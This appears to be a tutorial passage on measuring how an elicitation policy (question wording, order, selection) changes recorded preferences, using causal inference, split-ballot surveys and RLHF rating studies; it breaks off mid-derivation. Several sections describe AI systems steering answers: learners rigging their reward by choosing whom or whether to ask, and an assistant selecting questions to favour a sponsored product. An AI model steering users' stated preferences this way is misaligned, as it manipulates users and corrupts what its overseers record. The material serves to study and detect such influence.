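# How to test whether the way preferences are elicited shapes the answers recorded

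## What an elicitation policy is and how it can shape an answer

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Pollsters use questionnaires, psychologists and economists offer choices between gambles, and software now asks in conversation. An AI assistant, for example, may ask a new user a few questions and store the answers, or an estimate computed from them, to guide what it does later. The designer has to decide which questions to ask, how to word and order them, and when to stop. Any of these decisions can change what the system stores. Experiments can show whether that has happened, and to how many people, but they need exact terms for what they compare.

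An assistant that manages someone's e-mail, calendar and bills might ask, before it starts work, whether it should act on its own or check with the user first. Acting on its own is the easier preference to satisfy, because the assistant never has to wait for a reply or redo work that the user turns down. If its developers score it by how well it satisfies recorded preferences, it will score higher with users whose recorded preference is for it to act on its own.

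An *elicitation policy* is a rule for deciding what to ask, how to word and order the questions, and when to stop. These decisions may depend on earlier answers. A printed questionnaire is a rigid example. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for language models that adapt their answers to the user, describes a more flexible policy in which the model, at each turn, either asks about one more attribute of the user's preferences or stops asking and answers.

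The *recorded preference* is whatever the system stores when questioning ends, which may be a single answer ("check first") or an estimate built from several. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), an algorithm asks each participant to compare options and stores a set of weights, which a linear formula uses to calculate how good that person considers an option. The researchers then asked each participant ten more randomly chosen questions, and the stored weights predicted 75.8% of the answers on the strictest count. This tests how well the weights predict further answers from the same person, but not whether a different series of questions would have produced different weights.

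### One person, one record

Let $Y_i(p)$ be the preference the system would store for person $i$ if it questioned them under policy $p$. Suppose policy $p$ asks "Shall I just take care of things for you?" and policy $q$ asks "Should I act on my own or check with you first?" The system stores 1 for "act on its own" and 0 for "check first". For a user called Ana, $Y_{Ana}(p)$ might be 1 and $Y_{Ana}(q)$ might be 0. This would be a case of *influence*, which means that Ana's recorded preference would have been different under another elicitation policy. The term doesn't imply intent or harm.

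Influence in this sense is always relative to a second policy, so a claim that a new wording influences people must say which wording it is compared with. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a treatment has an effect only relative to another treatment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for limiting how far AI systems shift people's preferences, likewise measures the distance between the preferences expected under a candidate policy and those expected under a reference policy. It acknowledges that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context. An auditor of the assistant must also choose a reference, because no wording is inherently neutral.

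The assistant, however, questions Ana only once. If it uses $p$, it records $Y_{Ana}(p)$ and never observes $Y_{Ana}(q)$. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, call the two values potential outcomes because either could be observed beforehand, but at most one can be observed afterwards. Holland calls the inability to observe both the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways around it. The first relies on assumptions about the individual case. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can conclude what the switch does by assuming that the lamp behaves the same way over time and isn't changed by earlier flicks. These assumptions are harder to justify for Ana, because she will already have answered under $p$ when the assistant asks again under $q$, and the first answer may affect the second. The second, statistical way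 estimates an average effect instead of Ana's own, by randomly assigning some people to $p$ and others to $q$ and comparing the groups' answers.

Averages give the *net effect*, the difference between the average recorded preferences under two policies:

$$\text{net effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(q).$$

The *affected share* is the proportion of people whose recorded preference would differ between the two policies, so that $Y_i(p) \neq Y_i(q)$. It can be much larger than the net effect. Imagine 100 users, of whom 35 would be recorded as "act on its own" under either policy, 15 as "check first" under either, 30 as "act on its own" under $p$ only, and 20 as "act on its own" under $q$ only. Policy $p$ then records 65 users as "act on its own" and policy $q$ records 55, so the net effect is 10 percentage points, while the affected share is 50%.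 A randomised comparison estimates the 65 and the 55, but the affected share depends on each user's recorded preferences under both policies, which nobody observes together.

### Three ways to change the record

We cannot tell from an inequality between $Y_i(p)$ and $Y_i(q)$ alone why the answers differ. The mildest possibility is a *reporting effect*, in which the answer changes during questioning but the view behind it does not. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of survey answers that may have no opinion behind them, gives an example from the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from conservative to liberal. When the question did not mention "don't know", 4.7% gave that reply, compared with 22.4% when it did. Some respondents who were not offered the option probably placed themselves on the scale to oblige the interviewer,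 since one extra option is unlikely to have erased the political views of more than a sixth of the sample. The assistant's users may likewise say "sure, go ahead" when a question is plainly worded to invite that answer, but tell a friend the same evening that they would rather be consulted.

In a *lasting change*, the person's view itself changes, and the change shows when someone else asks later. If the assistant opens with ten questions about how tedious confirmation requests are, Ana may become convinced that they waste her time and say so to a different questioner next month. Similarly, a question about exercise sometimes prompts someone to take it up. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, pooled 96 studies that compared people who had answered questions about a behaviour, or about their thoughts on it, with people who had not been assessed.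 The average effect was real but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and it varied with the studies' risk of bias. Behaviour is also only indirect evidence of what a person thinks. So questions can change a person's views, but these studies give no reason to assume that a few questions usually change them much.

The remaining possibility is a *selection effect*, in which the choice of questions changes the recorded estimate even though no answer to any given question changes. This can happen in voting quizzes, which match users to parties by their reactions to a list of statements. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, simulated 500,000 configurations of 36 statements with a sample of Belgian voters and found that the choice of statements considerably affected which party the quiz recommended. A voter who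 answers honestly and consistently can still get different advice from two quizzes. Likewise, a user who wants the assistant to move meetings freely but never to pay a bill unasked will seem to favor independent action if all the questions are about meetings.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a selection effect into a simulated shopping assistant. In one case, headphones A score 9 out of 10 on a first attribute, 4 on wearing comfort and 6 on battery life, while headphones B score 4, 10 and 6. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. This covers an attribute on which B is better and one on which the two tie, but leaves out the one on which A is better. One simulated buyer puts 68% of the weight on the first attribute, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. Another puts 22% on the first attribute, 68% on comfort and 10%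 on battery life. Both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", so a recommender that sees only this exchange picks B for both. By Li's formula, which also makes a small deduction for price, B is worth more to the second buyer (0.801 against 0.530 for A), but A is worth more to the first (0.760 against 0.525 for B).

In 40 such cases, the language-model recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. When Li told the questioning model to ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The simulated buyers always answered truthfully, and the recommender had no information about who the sponsor was. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform gains from the sponsored product and told the model to stay helpful, changed no selections. The test involved no human shoppers and used a single product template. It shows that the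 choice of question alone can change the recommendation, but it does not support the idea that any hint of an incentive will make a model choose questions that favor the sponsor.

### Why a learner might steer

A questioner can influence answers by accident. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns what its goal is while collecting rewards for pursuing it. What people tell such a system affects how much reward it can get, so its influence on their answers may not be accidental.

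In their example, a child must choose between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer permanently fixes the child's career goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine. The assistant is in the child's position, with "act on its own" in place of "banker", "check first" in place of "doctor", and two ways of putting the question in place of the two parents. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would answer.

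Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". The child will hear the same answer whichever parent it asks, so asking only reveals which answer they share. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* when facts about the world, independent of the learner's actions, determine what the learner ends up learning, or at least the probability of each result. Otherwise, the process is *influenceable*.

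In the next case, each parent decides by an independent coin flip. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. Yet the process is influenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove it with the family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose some fact about this family settles the right career. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of banking without knowing whether the father would have agreed. For that certainty to be correct, banking must be the right career even when the father would have said "doctor". By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", medicine must be the right career even when the mother would have said "banker". Both cannot be true of the same family, so no such fact exists, and the answer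 is created by the child's choice of parent.

This process does have a weaker virtue, which Armstrong and colleagues call being *unriggable*: whatever the learner does, the result it should expect is the same. Formally, a learning process $\rho$ is unriggable if, for every history $h_m$ of actions and observations so far, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

has the same value for every policy $\pi$. Here $\pi$ is the learner's rule for acting, which includes its rule for asking, and $\xi$ is its prior belief about which world it is in. The sum runs over all complete histories $h_n$, and $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the average of the goals that the process might assign after $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities (each goal is a reward function, a rule that gives every complete history a score, so it makes sense to average them). With coin-flipping parents the sum comes to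 half the banker goal plus half the doctor goal, whichever parent the child asks.

Finally, suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". Asking the mother makes the sum equal to the banker goal, and asking the father makes it equal to the doctor goal. The process is *riggable*, meaning the learner can shift the expected result by choosing its actions. A child that maximizes reward asks the mother. If asking her carries a penalty of 1 whatever the career, the child still asks her, because it gets 9 rather than the 1 it would get from asking the father, even though the penalty leaves it worse off by the standards of both careers.

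Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin flips show that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess player whose colour depends on a coin flip and whose goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the player may swap the goals but not the colours. The probability that its goal is "white wins" is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The player should still swap, because it would then achieve its goal by losing, and it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. The swap reverses the goal for each result of the flip but leaves the average unchanged, so comparing averages would not detect it.

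The same paper reports experiments with simple software agents that learned by trial and error to move around a small grid, where they could visit a parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that asked neither parent was still treated as undecided, at even odds, and could go straight to the money for an expected reward of 4.9 by its own estimate. Asking would have committed it to the stethoscope, worth less than 1, so the trained agent did not ask. The assistant would be doing the same thing if it never asked about payments because the likely answer would oblige it to check.

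In these toy worlds, the agents can learn exactly what each parent will say. An assistant would have to learn the equivalent from its conversations, by finding out which openings tend to be followed by "go ahead". A system trained on many conversations seems well able to do this, provided that its training rewards it for the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy, which defines the goal by the answers that a fixed policy would have obtained, but without something like this, the incentive remains.

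### When no answer exists beforehand

Sometimes Ana has a true preference and a bad policy records it wrongly. But a good deal of research suggests that on many questions people have no settled preference to record.

As Smith recounts, the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated only weakly from one round to the next, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Real changes of mind did not explain this well, since answers four years apart typically agreed as closely as answers two years apart. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and that everyone else in effect answered at random, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. This model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in power and housing, and roughly on the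 others.

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reexamined the same survey and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes, because a person's responses can vary over time around a real attitude. Others blamed vague questions for the variation. Smith thought it was a mistake to draw a sharp line between having and lacking an attitude, and that people lie along a continuum. That seems the most sensible reading, and it still places many people close to having no attitude.

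Psychologists reached a related view from experiments on gambling. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. He describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with two bets. The safer one offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When asked to choose, people split about evenly. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. In a later experiment, Slovic and two colleagues traced 90% of such reversals to the change in the method of asking and 10% to circular preferences. Economists who tried to eliminate the effect mostly failed,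 though two teams succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The ratings that developers use to train language models show similar instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They collected 44 cases in which one person gave identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions describe only unstable ratings. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests are, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

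An auditor can still establish that the record depends on the policy without assuming a hidden true preference, because the definitions of influence, net effect and affected share use only $Y_i(p)$ and $Y_i(q)$. That evidence alone does not show which policy produced the better record. Suppose some users have never thought about whether the assistant should act on its own, and they answer by tossing a coin each time they are asked. Asking once will record half of them under "act on its own". Asking up to three times, and stopping at the first "act on its own", will record seven-eighths of them there. These users had no preference to misreport, yet a randomised comparison of the two policies would find a net effect of 37.5 percentage points.

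## Split-ballot experiments: randomising the wording of a question

Pollsters test whether the wording of a question changes the answers by writing two versions, putting each to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and comparing the replies. This is called a *split ballot*, and each version is a *form*. The archive that accompanies Schuman and Presser's *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* holds data from more than 200 such experiments in 34 surveys. The assistant's developers could run one with "Shall I just take care of things for you?" as form A and "Should I act on my own or check with you first?" as form B.

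### Running the experiment

The developers should first decide which feature of the wording they want to test. Forms A and B differ in two ways. Form A leaves out the possibility of checking first, and its phrase "just take care of things" makes acting alone sound like a favour. If the answers to the two forms differed, the developers wouldn't know which of these features mattered. They could find out by adding a third form, such as "Shall I act on my own?", which leaves out the alternative but has a plainer tone. YouGov, a polling company, used three forms to ask about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. When the question was worded to argue for leaving, the answers differed by 18 points from those to the form YouGov regarded as neutral. The difference was 13 points when the question was worded to argue for staying. Without the neutral form, YouGov couldn't have known how far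 each slanted question had moved people.

Everything except the wording should stay the same. If form A goes out in the phone app and form B on the website, a difference in answers might come from the device. The developers also need to decide how to record each answer before they see any. Here, a "yes" to form A would be recorded as "act on its own".

The assistant's developers then assign the forms at random. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* lists some ways pollsters do this. An interviewer can alternate the forms or flip a coin, a telephone survey can go by whether the last digit of the number is odd or even, and a computer can draw at random. Alternation is the weakest method, because an interviewer who knows which form comes next may let that affect whom they approach. The developers should randomise by person, so that someone who starts a second conversation doesn't see the other form.

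Randomisation makes it possible to attribute a difference in answers to the wording. If the assistant chose the form itself, and used form A mostly with users who had already delegated a lot of work to it, those users might say "go ahead" to any question, and form A would look more persuasive than it is. Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* explains that random assignment ignores people's earlier answers and personal characteristics. The groups will therefore be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so the difference between their average answers estimates the net effect of the wording. It does not estimate the share of people whose answers the wording changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

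Random groups can still differ by chance, and researchers often check for this. In *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005) compared the two halves of an American telephone sample on ten characteristics, including age, income and party. The halves did not differ significantly on any of them, and the lowest p-value, 0.08 for gender, is unremarkable among ten comparisons. The software that assigns the forms can also fail. In Liu and Cho's (2016) *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, a programming error disabled randomisation for the first 448 respondents, so the researchers discarded those answers and recruited more people.

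The groups may also stop being comparable after assignment. If form A irritates cautious users and some of them close the window, the people who remain in group A will be less cautious than those in group B. The developers should therefore report how many people started and how many finished under each form.

### The arithmetic

Suppose 1,000 people answer each form, and the assistant records 54% of group A and 46% of group B as "act on its own". The estimated net effect is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random draw to another, is

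$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1000} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 points. Dividing 8 by 2.2 (before rounding) gives a z-score of about 3.6. If the wording made no difference on average, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about three times in 10,000 experiments.

The developers should also report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3.6 to 12.4 points. An effect of 3.6 points might be tolerable, but 12.4 points would mean that the wording changes the record for one user in eight, on balance.

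Smaller effects need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each form needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

respondents, where $p$ is the share giving the answer in question. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call *power*. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.03$, $n$ comes to about 4,360 people per form. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect you want to detect multiplies the sample by four.

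With only 1,000 people per form, the developers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, but only about a 27% chance of detecting one of 3 points. They would also overestimate the 3-point effect whenever they detected it, because a gap would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction would therefore be too large by nearly 50% or more.

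### How much wording has mattered

In the best-known split ballot, reported in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic, 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them, a 21-point difference between logically equivalent answers. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can suggest approval, so people with no strong view avoid saying yes to either.

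Schuman and Presser found the asymmetry again in the 1970s, and researchers in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have studied it since. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments, including Rugg's, in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in all. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the asymmetry recurred in all 36 samples, across ten countries and seven languages.

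Klein and colleagues asked much the same question each time, which makes the effect sound more uniform than it is. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, describe an earlier meta-analysis of many different forbid/allow questions. The effect was large on average, but it varied so much that some experiments could be expected to show the reverse. In a 1989 test in the General Social Survey, 34% would "forbid" a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would "not allow" it, which is no real difference. But in the same year, 19% of Americans said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. If the assistant's developers find an 8-point effect in a question about calendars, they shouldn't assume the same effect in a question about payments.

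Wording effects can also depend on the country. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak", and 65.8% said yes. When the question read "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 randomly sampled respondents in the United States and ten other countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers found it only where people especially valued freedom, which suggests that the word affects answers by appealing to a value respondents already hold. A company that tests its assistant's questions only on American users therefore learns little about how wording affects users elsewhere.

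The General Social Survey has also run a long series of tests on public spending. It asks some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare", and others the same question about "assistance to the poor". Many more people answer "too little" when asked about "assistance to the poor". Across the spending questions, wording effects were consistent in 1984, 1985 and 1986, and they were not limited to people with little education or unstable attitudes. Wording can therefore affect even users who have thought about an issue.

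Some effects last for years, while others disappear as circumstances change. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that two form effects from 1974, one from adding a "don't know" option, generally appeared again in 1982. CBS News and The New York Times asked Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs, describing what it had achieved as either "removing Saddam Hussein from power" or "the result of the war". Frankovic says that early in the war more people thought it worthwhile under the first description, but that the difference was small or absent in later polls. The developers would have to repeat their test from time to time, particularly after an incident that changed how people felt about letting software act alone.

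The answers on offer and the order of the questions can matter as much as the wording. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* describes an experiment in which NORC, an American survey organisation, asked two groups about their social media use. One group chose from answers that ran from "½ hour or less" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other from a scale that began at "2½ hours or less". People who saw the lower scale reported less use, probably because they took the middle of the scale as normal. Silber and colleagues recount a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the country. The figure was 73% among respondents who had first said whether a communist country should admit American reporters.

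But Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception, and CBS found no difference in several tests that varied how a politician was named, such as "Rudolph" or "Rudy" Giuliani. Published examples overstate the usual effect because a 21-point gap is more likely to be published than a one-point gap.

### When the forms seem to agree

Sometimes the developers will hope to find no difference, for example if they want to shorten form B to "Should I act on my own, or not?" and keep using the old data alongside the new.

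Survey researchers have studied almost exactly this change. A *fully balanced* question spells out both positions, while a *minimally balanced* one spells out one position and adds only a few words such as "or not". Shaeffer and colleagues compared the two forms by asking whether the American government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism. In June 2002, 67.4% of the 479 people who got the minimally balanced form said it was doing enough, compared with 66.5% of the 487 who got the fully balanced form. That December, the researchers put the question near the end of a long interview to test whether tired respondents were more easily swayed by the wording. This time the figures were 64.2% of 581 for the minimally balanced form and 63.6% of 585 for the fully balanced form. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

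A result that isn't significant leaves open how large the effect might be. Shaeffer and colleagues caution that they only failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference, and only for one question. If each survey is treated as a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to +7 points in June and −5 to +6 in December. Both surveys are compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as that of "freedom" in 1974.

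Weak experiments can miss a real effect for years. As Shaeffer and colleagues recount, Schuman and Presser asked about a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage. Support was 38.3% when the question named only the law and 29.4% when it added "or do you oppose such a law?" Schuman and Presser reviewed a set of similar experiments, many of which found little effect, and concluded that this kind of balancing made little or no difference. Narayan and Krosnick pooled the experiments in 1996 and found a significant effect.

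To show that two forms are interchangeable, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least that large in one direction and that it is at least that large in the other. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can call the forms equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence, so a small, noisy experiment will fail it, even though such an experiment can easily find no significant difference.

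The 90% interval runs from −4.1 to +5.9 points for the June survey and from −4.0 to +5.2 for the December survey. Neither fits within a margin of 5 points either side of zero. Combining the two, with more weight on the larger survey, gives an interval from −2.7 to +4.1, which fits within 5 points but not within 3. The data therefore support the claim that the difference is probably within 5 points, which is weaker than "no difference" but more useful.

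The developers should set the margin before they collect data and base it on how they will use the answers. If a 3-point change in the records could decide whether the assistant pays bills without asking, the margin must be smaller than 3 points. An equivalence test with a 3-point margin needs about 4,760 people per form for 80% power when the true difference between the forms is zero, slightly more than a test to detect a 3-point effect.

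Comparing several forms at once also makes it easier to mistake chance for a wording effect. Liu and Cho tested fully balanced, unbalanced and two kinds of minimally balanced questions on the web. In their first experiment, slightly over 1,000 people saw each form. When asked whether the economy was getting better, 43% said yes to the fully balanced form and 38% to one of the minimally balanced forms, but a test across all four forms gave a p-value of 0.20. Taken alone, the 5-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. This is weak evidence of an effect, because four forms make six possible pairs and the widest gap can be picked out afterwards. It is also not evidence that the forms are equivalent. Of the 16 questions in the two experiments, only one gave a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

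Liu and Cho suspected that balancing the question would matter less on a screen, where respondents see both answers however the question is worded. That seems plausible. If the assistant asks its question aloud, or in a chat window without answer buttons, the user is given only the options that the question mentions, so telephone experiments may be a better guide than web surveys.

### Wording the questions that train a system

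People who rate text or behaviour for AI developers are also answering survey questions. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve split ballots in which Dutch readers rated the quality of a text, a task close to what many of these annotators do. Each experiment had roughly 120 to 200 readers, who saw positive questions ("the text is personal"), negative ones ("the text is impersonal") or scales running from one description to the other. For five of the thirteen word pairs, readers were more willing to reject the negative description than to accept the positive one. Readers asked how impersonal a text was rated it 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, than those asked how personal it was. The size of the effect varied widely between experiments, which used different texts, readers and layouts.

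In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two pieces of behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and an AI system learns behaviour that scores highly on that function. The algorithm has to assume a *preference model*, which describes how someone with a given reward function would choose. If people choose differently, it will infer their preferences wrongly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people choose to fit the assumed model.

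The subjects learned to drive a vehicle around a grid on a screen. They lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a red marker. They then compared pairs of short paths. In the *partial return* model, people prefer the path that collects more points. In the *regret* model, they prefer the path whose moves fall less short of the best possible ones. For example, one path might make three moves away from the marker and collect two coins, for a total of −1, while another makes three moves towards the marker and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Under partial return, people prefer the path with the coins. But that path leaves the vehicle six moves further from the marker, which more than cancels its 2-point lead, so under regret they prefer the path towards the marker.

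The researchers measured how well the answers fitted a model by their *cross-entropy*. For each pair, the model gives a probability that a person will prefer one path to the other,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the paths' scores under the model (with regret counted as negative). The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the scores differ by 2, the model expects the better path to win 88% of the time. An answer that agrees costs 0.13, an answer that disagrees costs 2.13, and a model that merely guessed would pay 0.69 every time. A lower average means that people are choosing more as the model predicts.

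In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned nine subjects to each of three forms that differed only in the question. A follow-up added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and assigned ten subjects to each form. Luck now affected the outcome, so the researchers could distinguish regret from a third model, *change in expected return*, which also counts a lucky outcome as a plus.

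| Experiment | Question | Model it was meant to favour | Shift towards that model, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tunnels | "Which path do you prefer?" | none (control) | – |
| No tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | partial return | small, significant (p < 0.05) |
| No tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | regret | smaller, not significant |
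| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer?" | none (control) | – |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | change in expected return | small, not significant |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | regret | small, not significant |

The question about which path people would "prefer to start with" also moved answers significantly towards the regret model (p < 0.05), although the researchers had written it to favour the other model. Designers evidently can't assume that a wording will have the effect they intend.

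These results are suggestive at best. The significance tests compared individual answers, matching each answer under a new wording with one about the same pair of paths under the control. But the researchers randomised people, and each person gave dozens of answers, which are likely to be correlated. Someone who likes coins, for example, will keep choosing them. If nine people give 50 answers each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the 450 answers carry about as much information as 130 answers from 130 different people, because the effective number is $450/(1 + 49 \times 0.05)$. Ignoring this correlation makes it too easy to get a significant result. The more intensive interventions in the same paper had clearer effects. One showed subjects each path's partial return or regret, with about 40 people per group, and another trained ten people per group to judge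 by one or the other. These shifted answers towards both models at p < 0.01.

The researchers then tested whether the wording affected what an algorithm would learn. They divided each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set, and worked out the best way to drive under it. They scored that driving on a scale where random moves get 0 and perfect driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. In the experiment without tunnels, when the algorithm assumed the matching model, both new questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question. With tunnels, the question written for change in expected return helped, while the one written for regret helped with larger training sets but matched or underperformed the control with smaller ones. The researchers judged this by inspecting the curves and did not run a significance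 test, but the results indicate that changing a few words can affect a trained system's behaviour as well as the answers it learned from.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report, in their review of earlier work, that people often adjust their judgments when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own view to teach it a norm. The review cites D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) for the position that such judgments are survey measurements, and that modelling preferences is therefore survey design. If so, developers who collect ratings should routinely run split ballots on their rating instructions, as pollsters do on their questionnaires.

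### When a form effect is a fault

A form effect is not necessarily a fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influence their subjects and count it as a success when the answers change. In a January 2019 survey, Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans thought plenty of "jobs" were available where they lived, but only 48% thought plenty of "good jobs" were. This 12-point split-ballot difference doesn't mean that either answer is distorted, because the questions ask about different things.

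Problems arise when a system treats the answer to one question as the answer to another. A researcher who asks about "better immediate outcomes" and treats the answers as judgments of immediate outcomes has asked a clear question. But it is a mistake for a developer to ask "Shall I just take care of things for you?" while the user is looking at a meeting invitation, then store a "yes" as permission to pay bills. The vague wording makes that mistake harder to notice.

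It also matters whether the designer has a standard to check the result against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught every subject the same scoring system, so they could test whether the new wording led to better driving by that standard. Training people to judge by partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly, which the fit alone would not have shown. Making people more predictable to an algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that it will serve them better. The assistant's developers have no such standard, because nobody taught Ana how much to value being consulted.

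The developers benefit when more users answer "act on its own", so they should write down why they prefer one form of the question before they learn which form produces more of those answers. If they would have rejected form A for producing fewer of them, clarity was not their real reason for choosing it.

### Choosing between the forms

The developers can't tell from a gap of 54% to 46% which figure is closer to what users want. Averaging the two won't help, since there is no reason to expect the midpoint to be more accurate than either figure. Even decades of research on the forbid/allow asymmetry have not established which wording is more accurate. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that the two questions are equally valid. People with similar attitudes express them differently in the answers that each question offers.

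Researchers can use outside evidence to judge which form is better. Shaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if one form produced more random error, its answers would be more weakly related to answers to related questions. In their second survey, they compared the forms on eight related questions. The fully balanced form had the stronger relationship on five and the minimally balanced form on three, but only one of the eight differences was significant, so neither form was clearly better. The assistant's developers could run a similar test by giving every user the same trial week, in which the assistant sometimes acts alone and sometimes checks first. They could then see which form's answers better predict the actions that users reverse. The trial has to be the same for everyone because if the assistant always checked with users who chose "check first", those users would have nothing to reverse.

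Even this kind of evidence is incomplete, because a form that pushes every borderline user towards "act on its own" can still rank users correctly from most to least willing to delegate. Its answers would predict reversals well even though the overall percentage was too high. NORC recommends interviewing people about how they understood a question, where time and money permit, because an interviewer can notice hesitation or confusion that percentages don't show.

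A split ballot also compares only the forms it includes. It does not measure the effect of a wording that the assistant improvises later, or of a conversation in which each question depends on the last answer. And it cannot detect an effect that all the forms share. If the assistant asks both questions, for example, some users may say "go ahead" out of politeness to it, and if this raises both percentages equally, the gap between them will stay the same.

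## How many individual answers change: asking the same person twice

In the developers' split ballot, the assistant recorded "act on its own" for 54% of the users who saw form A and 46% of those who saw form B. The wording could have produced this 8-point net effect by changing the answers of 8% of users, all in the same direction, or by changing every user's answer. To find out how many answers the wording changes, the developers have to ask some people twice.

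### What two percentages allow

Let $s$ be the share of users who would say "act on its own" to both forms. Since 54% say it to form A, the share who would say it only to form A is $0.54 - s$. Likewise, $0.46 - s$ would say it only to form B. The answers of these two groups depend on the form, so

$$\text{affected share} = (0.54 - s) + (0.46 - s) = 1 - 2s.$$

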